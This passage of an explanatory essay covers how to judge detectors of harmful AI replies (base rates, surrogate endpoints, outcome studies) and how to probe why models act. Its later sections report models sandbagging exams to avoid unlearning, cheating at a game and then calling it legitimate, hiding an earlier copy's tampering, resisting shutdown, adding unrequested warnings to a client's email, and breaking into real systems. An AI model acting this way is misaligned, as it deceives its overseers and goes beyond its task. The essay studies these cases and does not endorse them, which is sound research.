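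The zero in this calculation is reasonable only if "harm" means harm that the trace caused. If the operator counts every user who is worse off, the count will include some whose conversations were falsely flagged, such as the user who asked about tax records and slept badly for an unrelated reason. If 1 percent of users with falsely flagged conversations are worse off, the total rises to 2.3 percent, and more than a third of the users counted never received a reply with the trace.

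The figure of a tenth also has to describe flagged traces specifically. A detector probably catches the most blatant replies most easily. These may do more harm than subtle ones, or less if users find them easier to dismiss. Only studies that follow up on what happened after flagged replies can provide this figure.

### Scores are not probabilities

The office conversation's score of 0.91 only means a 91 percent chance that the trace is there if the detector is calibrated, which means that about 91 percent of the transcripts that score about 0.91 contain the trace.

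A detector calibrated on its training data can greatly overstate the probability of the trace in real traffic if the trace is rarer there. Suppose half of the training transcripts contained the trace, as did 91 percent of the training transcripts that scored 0.91. The odds were 1 to 1 before seeing a score and 91 to 9 after seeing 0.91, so that score has a likelihood ratio of about 10. If 1 in 10,000 real transcripts contains the trace, the odds after the same score are about 10 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.1 percent.

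This likelihood ratio differs from the earlier 95 because it applies to one exact score, whereas a flag shows only that the score was above the threshold. A score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than the average flag, and a score near the top of the scale is stronger evidence. An operator that keeps the scores as well as the flags can tell these cases apart.

Recalibration converts scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies, but it cannot make the detector better at telling true cases from innocent ones. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves this for tools that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. If recalibration keeps the defendants in the same order, the same people remain above a given threshold, so sensitivity, the false positive rate and the likelihood ratio don't change.

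Pollanen also calculates the likelihood ratio needed for half of all flags to be correct. It equals the odds against the outcome, which are 32 to 1 at a base rate of 3 percent and 99 to 1 at 1 percent. He estimates that existing court tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. For the million transcripts, the required ratio is 9,999.

### Which cases the base rate describes

The woman in the office conversation was worried about her colleagues. Should the base rate for her transcript come from all conversations, or only from those in which users suspect other people? Statisticians call the chosen group the reference class.

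Suppose that 10,000 of the million transcripts are about such suspicions and that they include 80 of the 100 true cases. The base rate in this group is 0.8 percent, 80 times higher than overall. If the likelihood ratio were still 95, precision would be 43 percent. But innocent conversations in this group look more like true cases, and the detector might flag 20 percent of them. It would raise 76 true flags and 1,984 false ones, for a precision of 3.7 percent. This is higher than the 0.9 percent for all flags, but far below 43 percent. An operator that switches to a narrower group has to measure the error rates there too.

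Abbasi and colleagues found large effects of this kind when they held the share of attacked sessions at 2 percent. One detector's precision was 11.7 percent when all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all were chosen to be difficult. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published method in which a language model judges whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it would have a precision of 5.4 percent on one benchmark and 32 percent on another. A detector's likelihood ratio therefore depends on the population of cases it is used on.

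The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine, cites a count of 53 papers with fake references among 4,841 at a machine learning conference, or 1.1 percent. But the tools check one reference at a time. If every paper had 50 references and each affected paper contained one fake, only about 1 reference in 4,600 would be fake. Likewise, a rate per user or per conversation is too high for a detector that scores single messages.

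The base rate must also be for the outcome the claim is about. Pollanen notes that 20 to 30 percent of defendants are arrested again before trial for any reason, and 2 to 5 percent for violence. A tool tested on rearrest for any reason will look far more precise than it is at predicting violence. For the same reason, an operator should not use the share of users who are distressed as the base rate for replies that cause distress.

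### When nobody knows the base rate

New kinds of AI behaviour often have no known base rate. Nobody knows what share of agent runs involve strategic deception, and earlier models may be a poor guide to the next one. If the base rate is a guess, the precision calculated from it is also a guess. Axelsson called the probabilities in his scenario "subjective" and wanted later researchers to measure them.

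One reply is to report the likelihood ratio, which does not require a base rate, and show how probable the trace is after a flag for a range of base rates. The table does this for the detector alone and for the two reviewers.

| Share of transcripts with the trace | Detector alone (ratio 95) | With the first reviewer (ratio 1,710) | With the reviewer who shares its mistakes (ratio 142.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
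| 1 in 100 | 49% | 95% | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 63% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Some recent evaluations already report results this way. Abbasi and colleagues use base rates from 1 to 10 percent. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, reports precision at a stated base rate instead of the precision measured on its test set.

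Comparing detectors by precision doesn't require the base rate either, because the detector with the higher likelihood ratio has the higher precision at any given base rate. This order may differ from their order on other measures. In *HALLMARK*, two DeepSeek models caught at least 89 percent of the bad references, but at a base rate of 2 percent their precision was below 3 percent, so a flag barely raised the probability that a reference was bad. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. If 1 percent of images were AI-generated, the single detector would have a precision of 57 percent and the combination 13 percent, because the combination's false positive rate was 9.4 times higher. This reversed the practical conclusion that the paper's earlier results had suggested.

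A flag is more likely to be right than wrong if the trace appears in more than 1 in (1 + likelihood ratio) transcripts, which is 1 in 96 for the detector alone. Readers who disagree about the base rate can compare their own estimates with this threshold. Someone who thinks that fewer than 1 percent of transcripts contain the trace should expect most of the detector's flags to be false, even without a more exact estimate.

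The likelihood ratio is uncertain too, and its uncertainty belongs in the report. If the 1 percent false positive rate came from only 1,000 innocent transcripts, its plausible range of 0.5 to 1.8 percent would put the ratio anywhere from 53 to 190, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. An operator could write:

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that the trace is present by about 95 (plausibly 53 to 190). The operator does not know what share of transcripts contain the trace. If 1 in 1,000 do, about 9 percent of flags are correct, but if 1 in 100,000 do, about 0.1 percent are.

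Even this may overstate what a flag shows when nobody has yet confirmed the behaviour in real use. The team will have measured sensitivity on constructed cases, which may not resemble real ones. The behaviour may also not occur at all, in which case every flag is false, however high the likelihood ratio.

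## Test whether the trace goes with harm

The estimate of how often a flag means harm assumed that a tenth of true traces lead to harm. To measure that fraction, someone has to find out what happened to people or programs after the trace appeared, and what would have happened without it. Running the detector or having reviewers read transcripts can't provide the figure.

The operator's use of the trace determines how strong its link to harm must be. An operator deciding which users to check on only needs the trace to be more common among people who come to harm, whether or not it caused the harm. If a developer retrains its chatbot, sees the flags fall by half and announces that users are safer, it is also assuming that changing the trace changes the harm. Doctors once made the same assumption about heart drugs, and patients died as a result.

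### Surrogate endpoints

Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, something quicker or easier to observe than the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing this would save lives.

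The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. The researchers first gave the drugs openly to heart attack survivors with extra beats and kept the patients who did well on the surrogate, meaning that a drug largely suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to a drug had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo (3.5 percent).

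Extra beats did correlate with death, but they may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, so suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythms themselves.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice had set out what a surrogate must do to replace the true outcome in a trial. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. For this to hold, the treatment should change both, and the surrogate should predict the outcome. The most demanding condition is that, once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received gives no further information about the outcome:

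P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The drugs in CAST failed this condition because they affected survival in ways that the count of extra beats did not capture.

Retraining a chatbot could also reduce flags without reducing harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags conversations from 10 percent of users, and that 20 percent of flagged users and 2 percent of the others come to harm, which is 3.8 percent of all users. The developer retrains the model, and the share of users flagged drops to 2 percent. If the harm rates among flagged and unflagged users stay the same, 2.4 percent of all users now come to harm, and the drop in flags reflects a real improvement. But the model may have learned to encourage the same unfounded suspicions in words that the detector misses. If harm among unflagged users rises to 4 percent as a result, the overall rate rises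 to 4.3 percent, even though flags have fallen by four-fifths.

Prentice's last condition is hard to confirm in a single study, because failing to find a remaining effect of the treatment doesn't prove there is none. Later statisticians therefore compared many trials to see whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also changed the outcome most. To do the same for a detector, a team would need the flag rate and a measured outcome for each of several versions of a model.

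### Manipulative language and changed minds

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured a trace and an outcome in the same conversations. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. Two groups then talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards.

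In both chat groups, the model had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one option. Under explicit steering, its instructions told it to use particular manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, the instructions did not mention the cues and told it not to deceive the participant or make up misinformation. The cards also favoured one side, so the control group shows the effect of one-sided reading rather than no influence.

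Afterwards, participants gave their view again. Those who started at the midpoint, or on the side the model or cards favoured, counted as strengthened if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. Those who started on the other side counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. The researchers also tested whether people would act on their views. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group the researchers had invented. In finance, they divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two fictitious supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

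The researchers measured the trace by having an LLM judge check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group. They scored only the policy experiments because they had validated the judge only on that subject. The table gives the policy results, with outcome percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

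| Public policy | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| View strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| View flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

People in both chat groups changed their views and signed the petition significantly more often than people in the card group. Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two chat groups. A developer that switched from explicit to non-explicit instructions would have cut the cue rate by 71 percent with no detectable change in how many people the model persuaded.

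There may still have been a change that the study was too small to detect. The share of flipped views differed by about 3 percentage points between the chat groups, and the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point difference in the opposite direction to a 9-point difference in the same direction. For comparison, talking to the explicitly steered model instead of reading cards raised the share by about 18 points.

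The cues could have had a large effect on the people who saw them. The cue rates are per reply, while the outcomes are per person. If cues occurred independently in each reply of a five-reply conversation, about 84 percent of people under explicit steering would have seen at least one, compared with 37 percent under non-explicit steering, a gap of 47 points. If the true difference in flipped views were 9 points, which the experiment can't rule out, the cues would have changed the minds of about a fifth of the additional people who saw one.

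In finance and health, explicit steering sometimes changed more views than non-explicit steering. It strengthened 49 percent of investment preferences, compared with 42 percent under non-explicit steering, and flipped 55 percent of supplement preferences, compared with 41 percent. Both differences were statistically significant. But nobody scored the replies in these experiments, so it is unclear whether the cues were responsible. The instructions may also have affected the replies in other ways, since the non-explicit version forbade deception.

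The researchers also tested individual cues within the policy conversations. Othering and raising doubts about other people or institutions were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. The model may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting, so the second result doesn't show that these appeals put people off. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. At the usual 5 percent level, an average of one test in 20 comes out significant by chance when there is no real link.

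Errors by the judge could also have hidden a link, because random mislabelling pulls correlations towards zero. The judge was 94.8 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57.3 percent accurate on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement between experts and lay raters was slightly below zero. Such low agreement on which replies are manipulative makes it hard to show that manipulative replies have any effect.

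Even a strong link to these outcomes would not have shown a link to harm. Changing one's mind about high-speed rail is not harmful in itself, and people may do so for good reasons. The researchers chose mild outcomes because causing real harm would be unethical. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of view, however the model brought it about.

The study gives developers good reason not to treat a low rate of manipulative cues as evidence that a model is unpersuasive, but it does not show that the cues are harmless. Companies would also need to check for a link between the cues and outcomes in each place where they want to rely on one, because every outcome in every subject differed between at least two of the three countries.

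### Harm that leaves no trace

A study that follows up only flagged conversations will miss harm from replies that look entirely helpful. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including arithmetic and reading comprehension. Some participants had an AI assistant for part of the session and then lost it, while others worked alone throughout. The assistant improved performance while it was available. But after only about ten minutes of help, the people who lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who had worked alone.

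This is an impairment, and random assignment shows that using the assistant caused it. A correct answer to an arithmetic problem contains nothing for a detector of manipulation or deception to flag. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to immediate answers and miss out on working through difficulties. They warn that the effect could build up with daily use, but this is a conjecture. Their outcome measure, a test without the assistant, is worth copying because it doesn't rely on users noticing that they have got worse.

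*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports two studies. In one, researchers ran automatic classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to find emotional cues, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. In the other, a trial of wellbeing, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

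In both the survey and the trial, very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. A small group of users also accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues the classifiers detected. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people dependent, or people already inclined to dependence may have used it more.

The random assignment supports conclusions about the voices and the types of conversation, for which the results were mixed, but not about the cues that the classifiers detect, because the researchers didn't assign those. To find out whether affectionate replies make people more dependent, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to a chatbot that gives fewer of them.

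### Biology tests and laboratory work

For a dangerous capability, the trace is a correct answer and the feared outcome is that someone uses the model's help to do damage. Researchers can't test for that outcome directly, but they can test whether a model helps beginners do practical work that requires similar skills.

By 2025, models were scoring very well on the written tests. A member of the team behind the main laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Models also helped novices with biology tasks done at a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The one exception was a test of long-form virology answers, where novices scored about the same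 with and without a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carried over to the laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on the skills needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

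The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, but with so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Access to the models could have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

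Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The non-significant result is therefore much better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the language model group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The language model group also got further through the steps of the tasks. In an analysis of all five tasks combined, designed after the main results, the estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with the models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

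One explanation for the gap between test results and laboratory results is that beginners ask poor questions and can't recognise wrong answers. Another is that practical work depends on skills that text does not convey well. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a third explanation in the trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks, which was that the models often gave wrong advice. The reanalysis also shows how a proxy can mislead even within a randomised trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before doing any practical work. Of the 60 people in the language model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to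 their notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

On the first count, about a fifth of the people who had chosen correctly succeeded at the practical stage, so lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. On the second, about two-fifths succeeded, and mistakes before the practical stage explain much more of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that future trials could find a larger benefit. That prediction is reasonable, so the 2025 result is poor evidence that current models would not help. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

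Even if a future trial did find a large benefit, it would not by itself show that harm would follow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the study in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The forecast suggests how much weight experts put on laboratory results, but it is a judgement that no trial could test.

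### What users did after flagged replies

When flags are shown to users, the warning also has to change what they do if it is to prevent harm. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that checks each chatbot reply as the user reads it. A language model, by default from a different company than the chatbot, looks for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence, flattery and possible invented facts. If it finds one, the extension puts a small label under the reply but doesn't block anything. Clicking the label opens an explanation, and the extension highlights the relevant passage.

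Forty-five frequent chatbot users had the extension for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms from AI, and they found the tool useful and not very disruptive. But greater awareness did not always lead to a discernible change in behaviour. One participant reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how many replies were flattering.

This is weak evidence about whether the flagged replies were harmful. A user who ignores a warning about flattery may be in no danger from it, or may be in danger but not believe the warning. The group was also small and the study short. But the finding is useful to a company planning to show warnings, because it means that neither the number of warnings nor users' approval of them is good evidence that the warnings protect anyone. Elangovan and colleagues measured awareness and behaviour separately; asking only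 about awareness would have made the tool look more effective.

In a later version, researchers could hide a random half of the warning labels and compare what users do next, such as checking a source or acting on the advice. This would show how the labels affect users, but researchers would have to vary the replies to measure the replies' own effect.

### Choosing a study

The team should first write down which outcome it will measure and when. "Harm to users" is too vague, but "sleeping less than six hours on at least three of the next seven nights" would be specific enough. The outcome data should come from a source other than the transcript that the detector read, because otherwise the study may only show that two readings of the same text agree.

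If the team can vary the trace without putting anyone at serious risk, it should run a randomised trial. This is easiest for software, which harms no one if it stays in a test environment. To find out whether "Let's hack" in a coding agent's reasoning goes with broken programs, researchers can run the agent many times on the same tasks and test the programs it produces. They can then remove the flagged plan from randomly chosen runs before the agent continues, and see whether the programs from those runs fail less often.

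In experiments with people, it is usually better to remove a suspected harm than to introduce one. A company that has trained a less flattering model can give it to a random half of users during a gradual release and compare the two halves later. But most users would never have encountered the trace with the old model, which dilutes the effect. Suppose that 2 percent of users have the bad outcome without the trace and 12 percent with it, and that 1 percent of users of the old model encounter it. The overall rates are then 2.1 percent for the old model and 2 percent for the new one. The trial would need about 315,000 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

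The experiment needs far fewer people if the random choice happens when the detector raises a flag. Each time the detector flags a draft reply, the system could randomly either send it as written or replace it with one that lacks the trace. Low precision makes the harm harder to find and also increases the number of people needed to study it. If every flag were correct, the comparison would be between 12 percent and 2 percent, and about 100 people in each group would be enough. If only a tenth of the flags were correct, the comparison would be between 3 percent and 2 percent, and each group would need about 3,800.

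This design requires knowingly sending users some flagged replies. That would be acceptable for mild flattery if the users had agreed to take part, but not for replies that confirm delusions. The result also applies only to traces that the detector catches.

The laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR's post therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether people are still correctly interpreting the cheaper tests used on every new model. It also recommends recording predictions beforehand. The trial's result surprised most of the experts who had forecast it, and without their forecasts people could easily have said afterwards that everyone expected it.

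When a trial would be unethical or too slow, the team can follow up flagged and unflagged cases instead. It should ask both groups the same questions at the same time, and whoever collects the answers should not know which users were flagged. The main problem is that the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose that half of flagged users were already anxious, compared with a tenth of unflagged users, and that 12 percent of anxious people and 2 percent of others sleep badly whatever the chatbot writes. Then 7 percent of flagged users will sleep badly, compared with 3 percent of unflagged users, even though the replies have no effect.

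The woman who asked about her colleagues should therefore be compared with people who brought similar suspicions to the chatbot and got a more careful answer. Where it can, the team should also record how users were doing before the reply, for example through a regular survey of all participants. Even carefully matched groups may differ in ways the team didn't measure, so a follow-up study can give stronger support for using the trace to decide whom to check on than for claiming that the replies caused harm. The team also needs to count people who don't answer the survey. If the worst-affected users stop using the chatbot and don't respond, the flagged group will look healthier than it is.

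User reports are the easiest evidence to collect and the only kind that can arrive before anyone has thought of a question to investigate. A report that someone lost a job after acting on a chatbot's advice can reveal a type of harm that no detector was looking for, and investigators can sometimes confirm the sequence of events from messages and records. But reports can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many affected people didn't report. A lack of reports is especially weak evidence that no one's beliefs were distorted, because people who still hold a distorted belief see nothing to complain about. A team with only reports should use them to choose which outcome to measure in a follow-up study or trial, and should treat the share of traces that lead to harm as unknown in its calculations until it has run one.

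## Investigate why the model acted as it did

Suppose a company catches its coding agent putting a bug into the software that monitors the agent. The code shows what the agent did, and tests can show what damage the bug would have caused, but the company still doesn't know why the agent did it. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) use this case to explain why motive matters. The agent may have been scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't share), or it may have been confused or made a mistake. Each possibility calls for a response, but a fix for confusion would do little to prevent scheming.

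### A model's account of itself

To find a model's motive, investigators can start with its chain of thought, which often contains explanations they would not have thought of. But the chain of thought is the model's own account of its behaviour, and it can leave out the real reason for an act.

In some experiments, researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, for example in the question's metadata. The hint often made a model switch to the suggested answer, but the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. The model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, as Hopkins and colleagues suggested about their starred answers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) notes that some people have interpreted such omissions as attempts to deceive.

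Asking the model afterwards can also produce unreliable answers. Singh and colleagues gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking a number-guessing game with unreliable feedback. The game's code revealed which file held the secret number, and the model read that file in 76.8 percent of runs. When the researchers asked whether this had been a legitimate solution, it said yes about 80 percent of the time. When they showed it the same kind of run and asked about it in the third person, it never said yes. Its first answer may have been a rationalisation, so it is poor evidence of the model's reasoning while it was cheating.

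### From explanations to experiments

Singh and colleagues recommend reading many transcripts to form hypotheses, testing these by changing the prompt or the environment, and then checking the result with other methods. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a conference paper on the same approach, explains that the last step is necessary because nobody knows a model's true reasons, so the best available standard is agreement among independent experiments.

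The list of hypotheses should include benign ones. In a companion post, Kroiz and Singh (2026) describe several that they met while building more than 20 test environments:

- **Ambiguous instructions.** In tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, models resisted being shut down. The resistance vanished when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, even if the model would be wiped and replaced.
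- **A nudge from the setting.** One environment contained a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, with advice to leave a file out of a report and a reason for doing so. A model that left the file out may just have taken the advice.
- **An artificial setting.** A model that finds the answer to a game in the game's own code may conclude that finding it is the puzzle.

Role-play and a changed belief, which also make it hard to label cases of deception, belong on the list too.

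The next step is to find a change for which two hypotheses predict different behaviour, and to make only that change. For the chatbot that told a woman her colleagues were plotting against her, an investigator might plan these tests:

| Possible reason for the reply | Change to the conversation | Expected result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with whatever the user thinks | She gives the same facts but says they probably mean nothing | It agrees that they mean nothing |
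| It took the conversation for fiction | She says that these are her real colleagues | It becomes more cautious |
| It thought the evidence was strong | She adds that her manager's emails often go to spam | It becomes less certain |
| The operator had instructed it to support users' views | The investigator removes that instruction | It confirms the suspicion less often |

Investigators have to run each version of a prompt many times, because a model can act differently on the same prompt. Singh and colleagues restarted Kimi K2 Thinking from two different opening paragraphs of its own reasoning about the number game. It cheated in 96 of 147 runs after one opening (65 percent) and in 63 of 167 after the other (38 percent). Someone who compared only one run of each version could easily mistake this kind of variation for an effect of changing the prompt.

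### Why Kimi K2.5 warned the investors

Singh and colleagues' most detailed example is about an act that many people would approve of. They asked Kimi K2.5, a newer Moonshot model, to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review which revealed that its main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65 percent of runs, the model added a warning to the email.

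The researchers first replaced the surveillance content with routine material. The warnings stopped completely, so the model was responding to what it had read about surveillance and not adding warnings out of habit. From its reasoning they drew up possible motives, including ethics, the law, and protecting the investors or the company. They also noted that the model often mentioned working in an automated process that people rarely checked. They then changed the setting to test each possibility:

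| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance content replaced with routine material | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Legal review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Legal review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| Model told that a warning would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Statement about the automated process removed | 51% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

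Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single change, but more than half of the warnings remained. They almost disappeared only when the researchers removed several factors together, which suggests that more than one factor contributed to them. The ethical change replaced surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles, which probably also made the company look like a safer investment. The drop in warnings may therefore not be due to ethics alone.

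The researchers changed the recipient of the emails and found that general disapproval of surveillance could not fully explain the model's behaviour. The model gave a warning in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, 56 percent of those to a potential buyer, 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to a landlord. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model was partly protecting people who were about to make a financial decision without knowing the facts.

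The model's own explanations were less informative. When it had to justify each edit, it mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law more often than ethics, although removing the ethical content had the larger effect on its behaviour. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it ranked human rights first, which fits the experiments better.

Testing factors one at a time could also have hidden a cause. At first, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65 to 59 percent. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same move lowered it from 19 to 3 percent.

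The model may also have been reacting to signs that it was in a test. Its output mentioned being in a test in fewer than 10 percent of runs, and it behaved almost identically in those runs and the others. One reader objected that the model might nearly always recognise a test but only sometimes mention it, in which case the comparison would not show whether recognising a test affects its behaviour. This is hard to rule out by reading transcripts.

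### Checking what a change did

A change can fail to affect what the researchers meant it to affect. In another of their tests, DeepSeek R1 often did badly on purpose in an arithmetic exam. The researchers suspected that it had misunderstood what the user wanted, so they added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs. This result doesn't rule out confusion as the cause, because the new sentence had not cleared it up. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted the sentence and then decided that another document mattered more.

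A change made to test one cause can also introduce another. When the researchers described the number game as casual entertainment instead of a serious evaluation, cheating fell from 76.8 to 56.5 percent. In some of the casual runs, however, the model treated the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged it to cheat. The serious framing may therefore have increased cheating by more than the measured 20 points.

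When two explanations predict the same change in behaviour, a separate measurement can help to choose between them. In a third test, R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making an exam too easy, to stop people from assessing the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee, R1 concealed it in only 7.4 percent. R1 might have wanted to be consistent with its earlier self, or it might have trusted a note from itself more than one from an employee. Its reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2 and 16.6 percent), which counts against the second explanation.

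### The dispute over o3

The arithmetic exam led to a disagreement about how much such experiments can prove. The model reads that if it scores above 50 percent, its developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 scored at or below the limit in 60.5 percent of runs, and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6 percent. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called sandbagging, and here it could be a sign that a model is acting to avoid the consequences of a high score.

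R1's reasoning suggested a less alarming explanation. According to the prompt, the user wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed, and a high score would prevent deployment, so R1 sometimes inferred that the user wanted a low score. The researchers tried two sets of changes to the prompt, both of which removed the sentence about deployment. One also marked the passage about consequences as meant only for developers, and the other moved it into a log of deleted text, with a note that the policy still applied. The changes reduced sandbagging to as little as 4.2 percent for R1 and to zero for o3. Singh and colleagues wrote that ambiguous instructions fully explained both models' behaviour, although elsewhere in the post they said they were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full chain of thought.

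In the comments, a researcher on an earlier study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, disagreed about o3. That study had varied the consequence of a high score. He argued that if o3 had only misunderstood the task, it should also have sandbagged when the consequence was unrelated to its own future, but it did not.

One of the authors replied that confusion could explain this too. A prompt about deployment conflicts with the document only when the document describes a consequence that would prevent deployment. If it describes a different consequence, the model has no reason to think that the user wants a low score.

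The critic then provided results from prompts that did not mention deployment, with 200 runs for each version. In many of these, o3 still sandbagged when a high score would lead to unlearning or prevent deployment. It showed no statistically significant sandbagging when the consequence was unrelated. The author accepted that these results answered his objection.

By the end of the exchange, the authors regretted their original wording and had limited their claims to their own version of the test. They said o3's behaviour in that version was consistent with confusion, but that this explanation was far from proven. They also thought it plausible that o3 had some tendency to seek deployment. The critic claimed only that confusion could not explain all of the sandbagging. The two sides still disagreed about how strong the evidence was for anything beyond confusion.

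The critic has the better argument about the first experiment. If sandbagging stops when the instructions become clear, unclear instructions were necessary for it in that setting, but they may not have been sufficient. A model might sandbag only when it is trying to avoid the consequences and can also interpret the instructions to mean that the user would approve. He also warned that investigators can probably always find some combination of changes that makes bad behaviour disappear. Singh and colleagues did not search for one on o3, since they applied the changes they had developed on R1 without adjustment. But a company that wants to clear its own model could easily search for one. To reduce that risk, investigators should choose the changes beforehand and test the worrying explanation as seriously as the benign one.

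### When Anthropic's models entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find hidden information in a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

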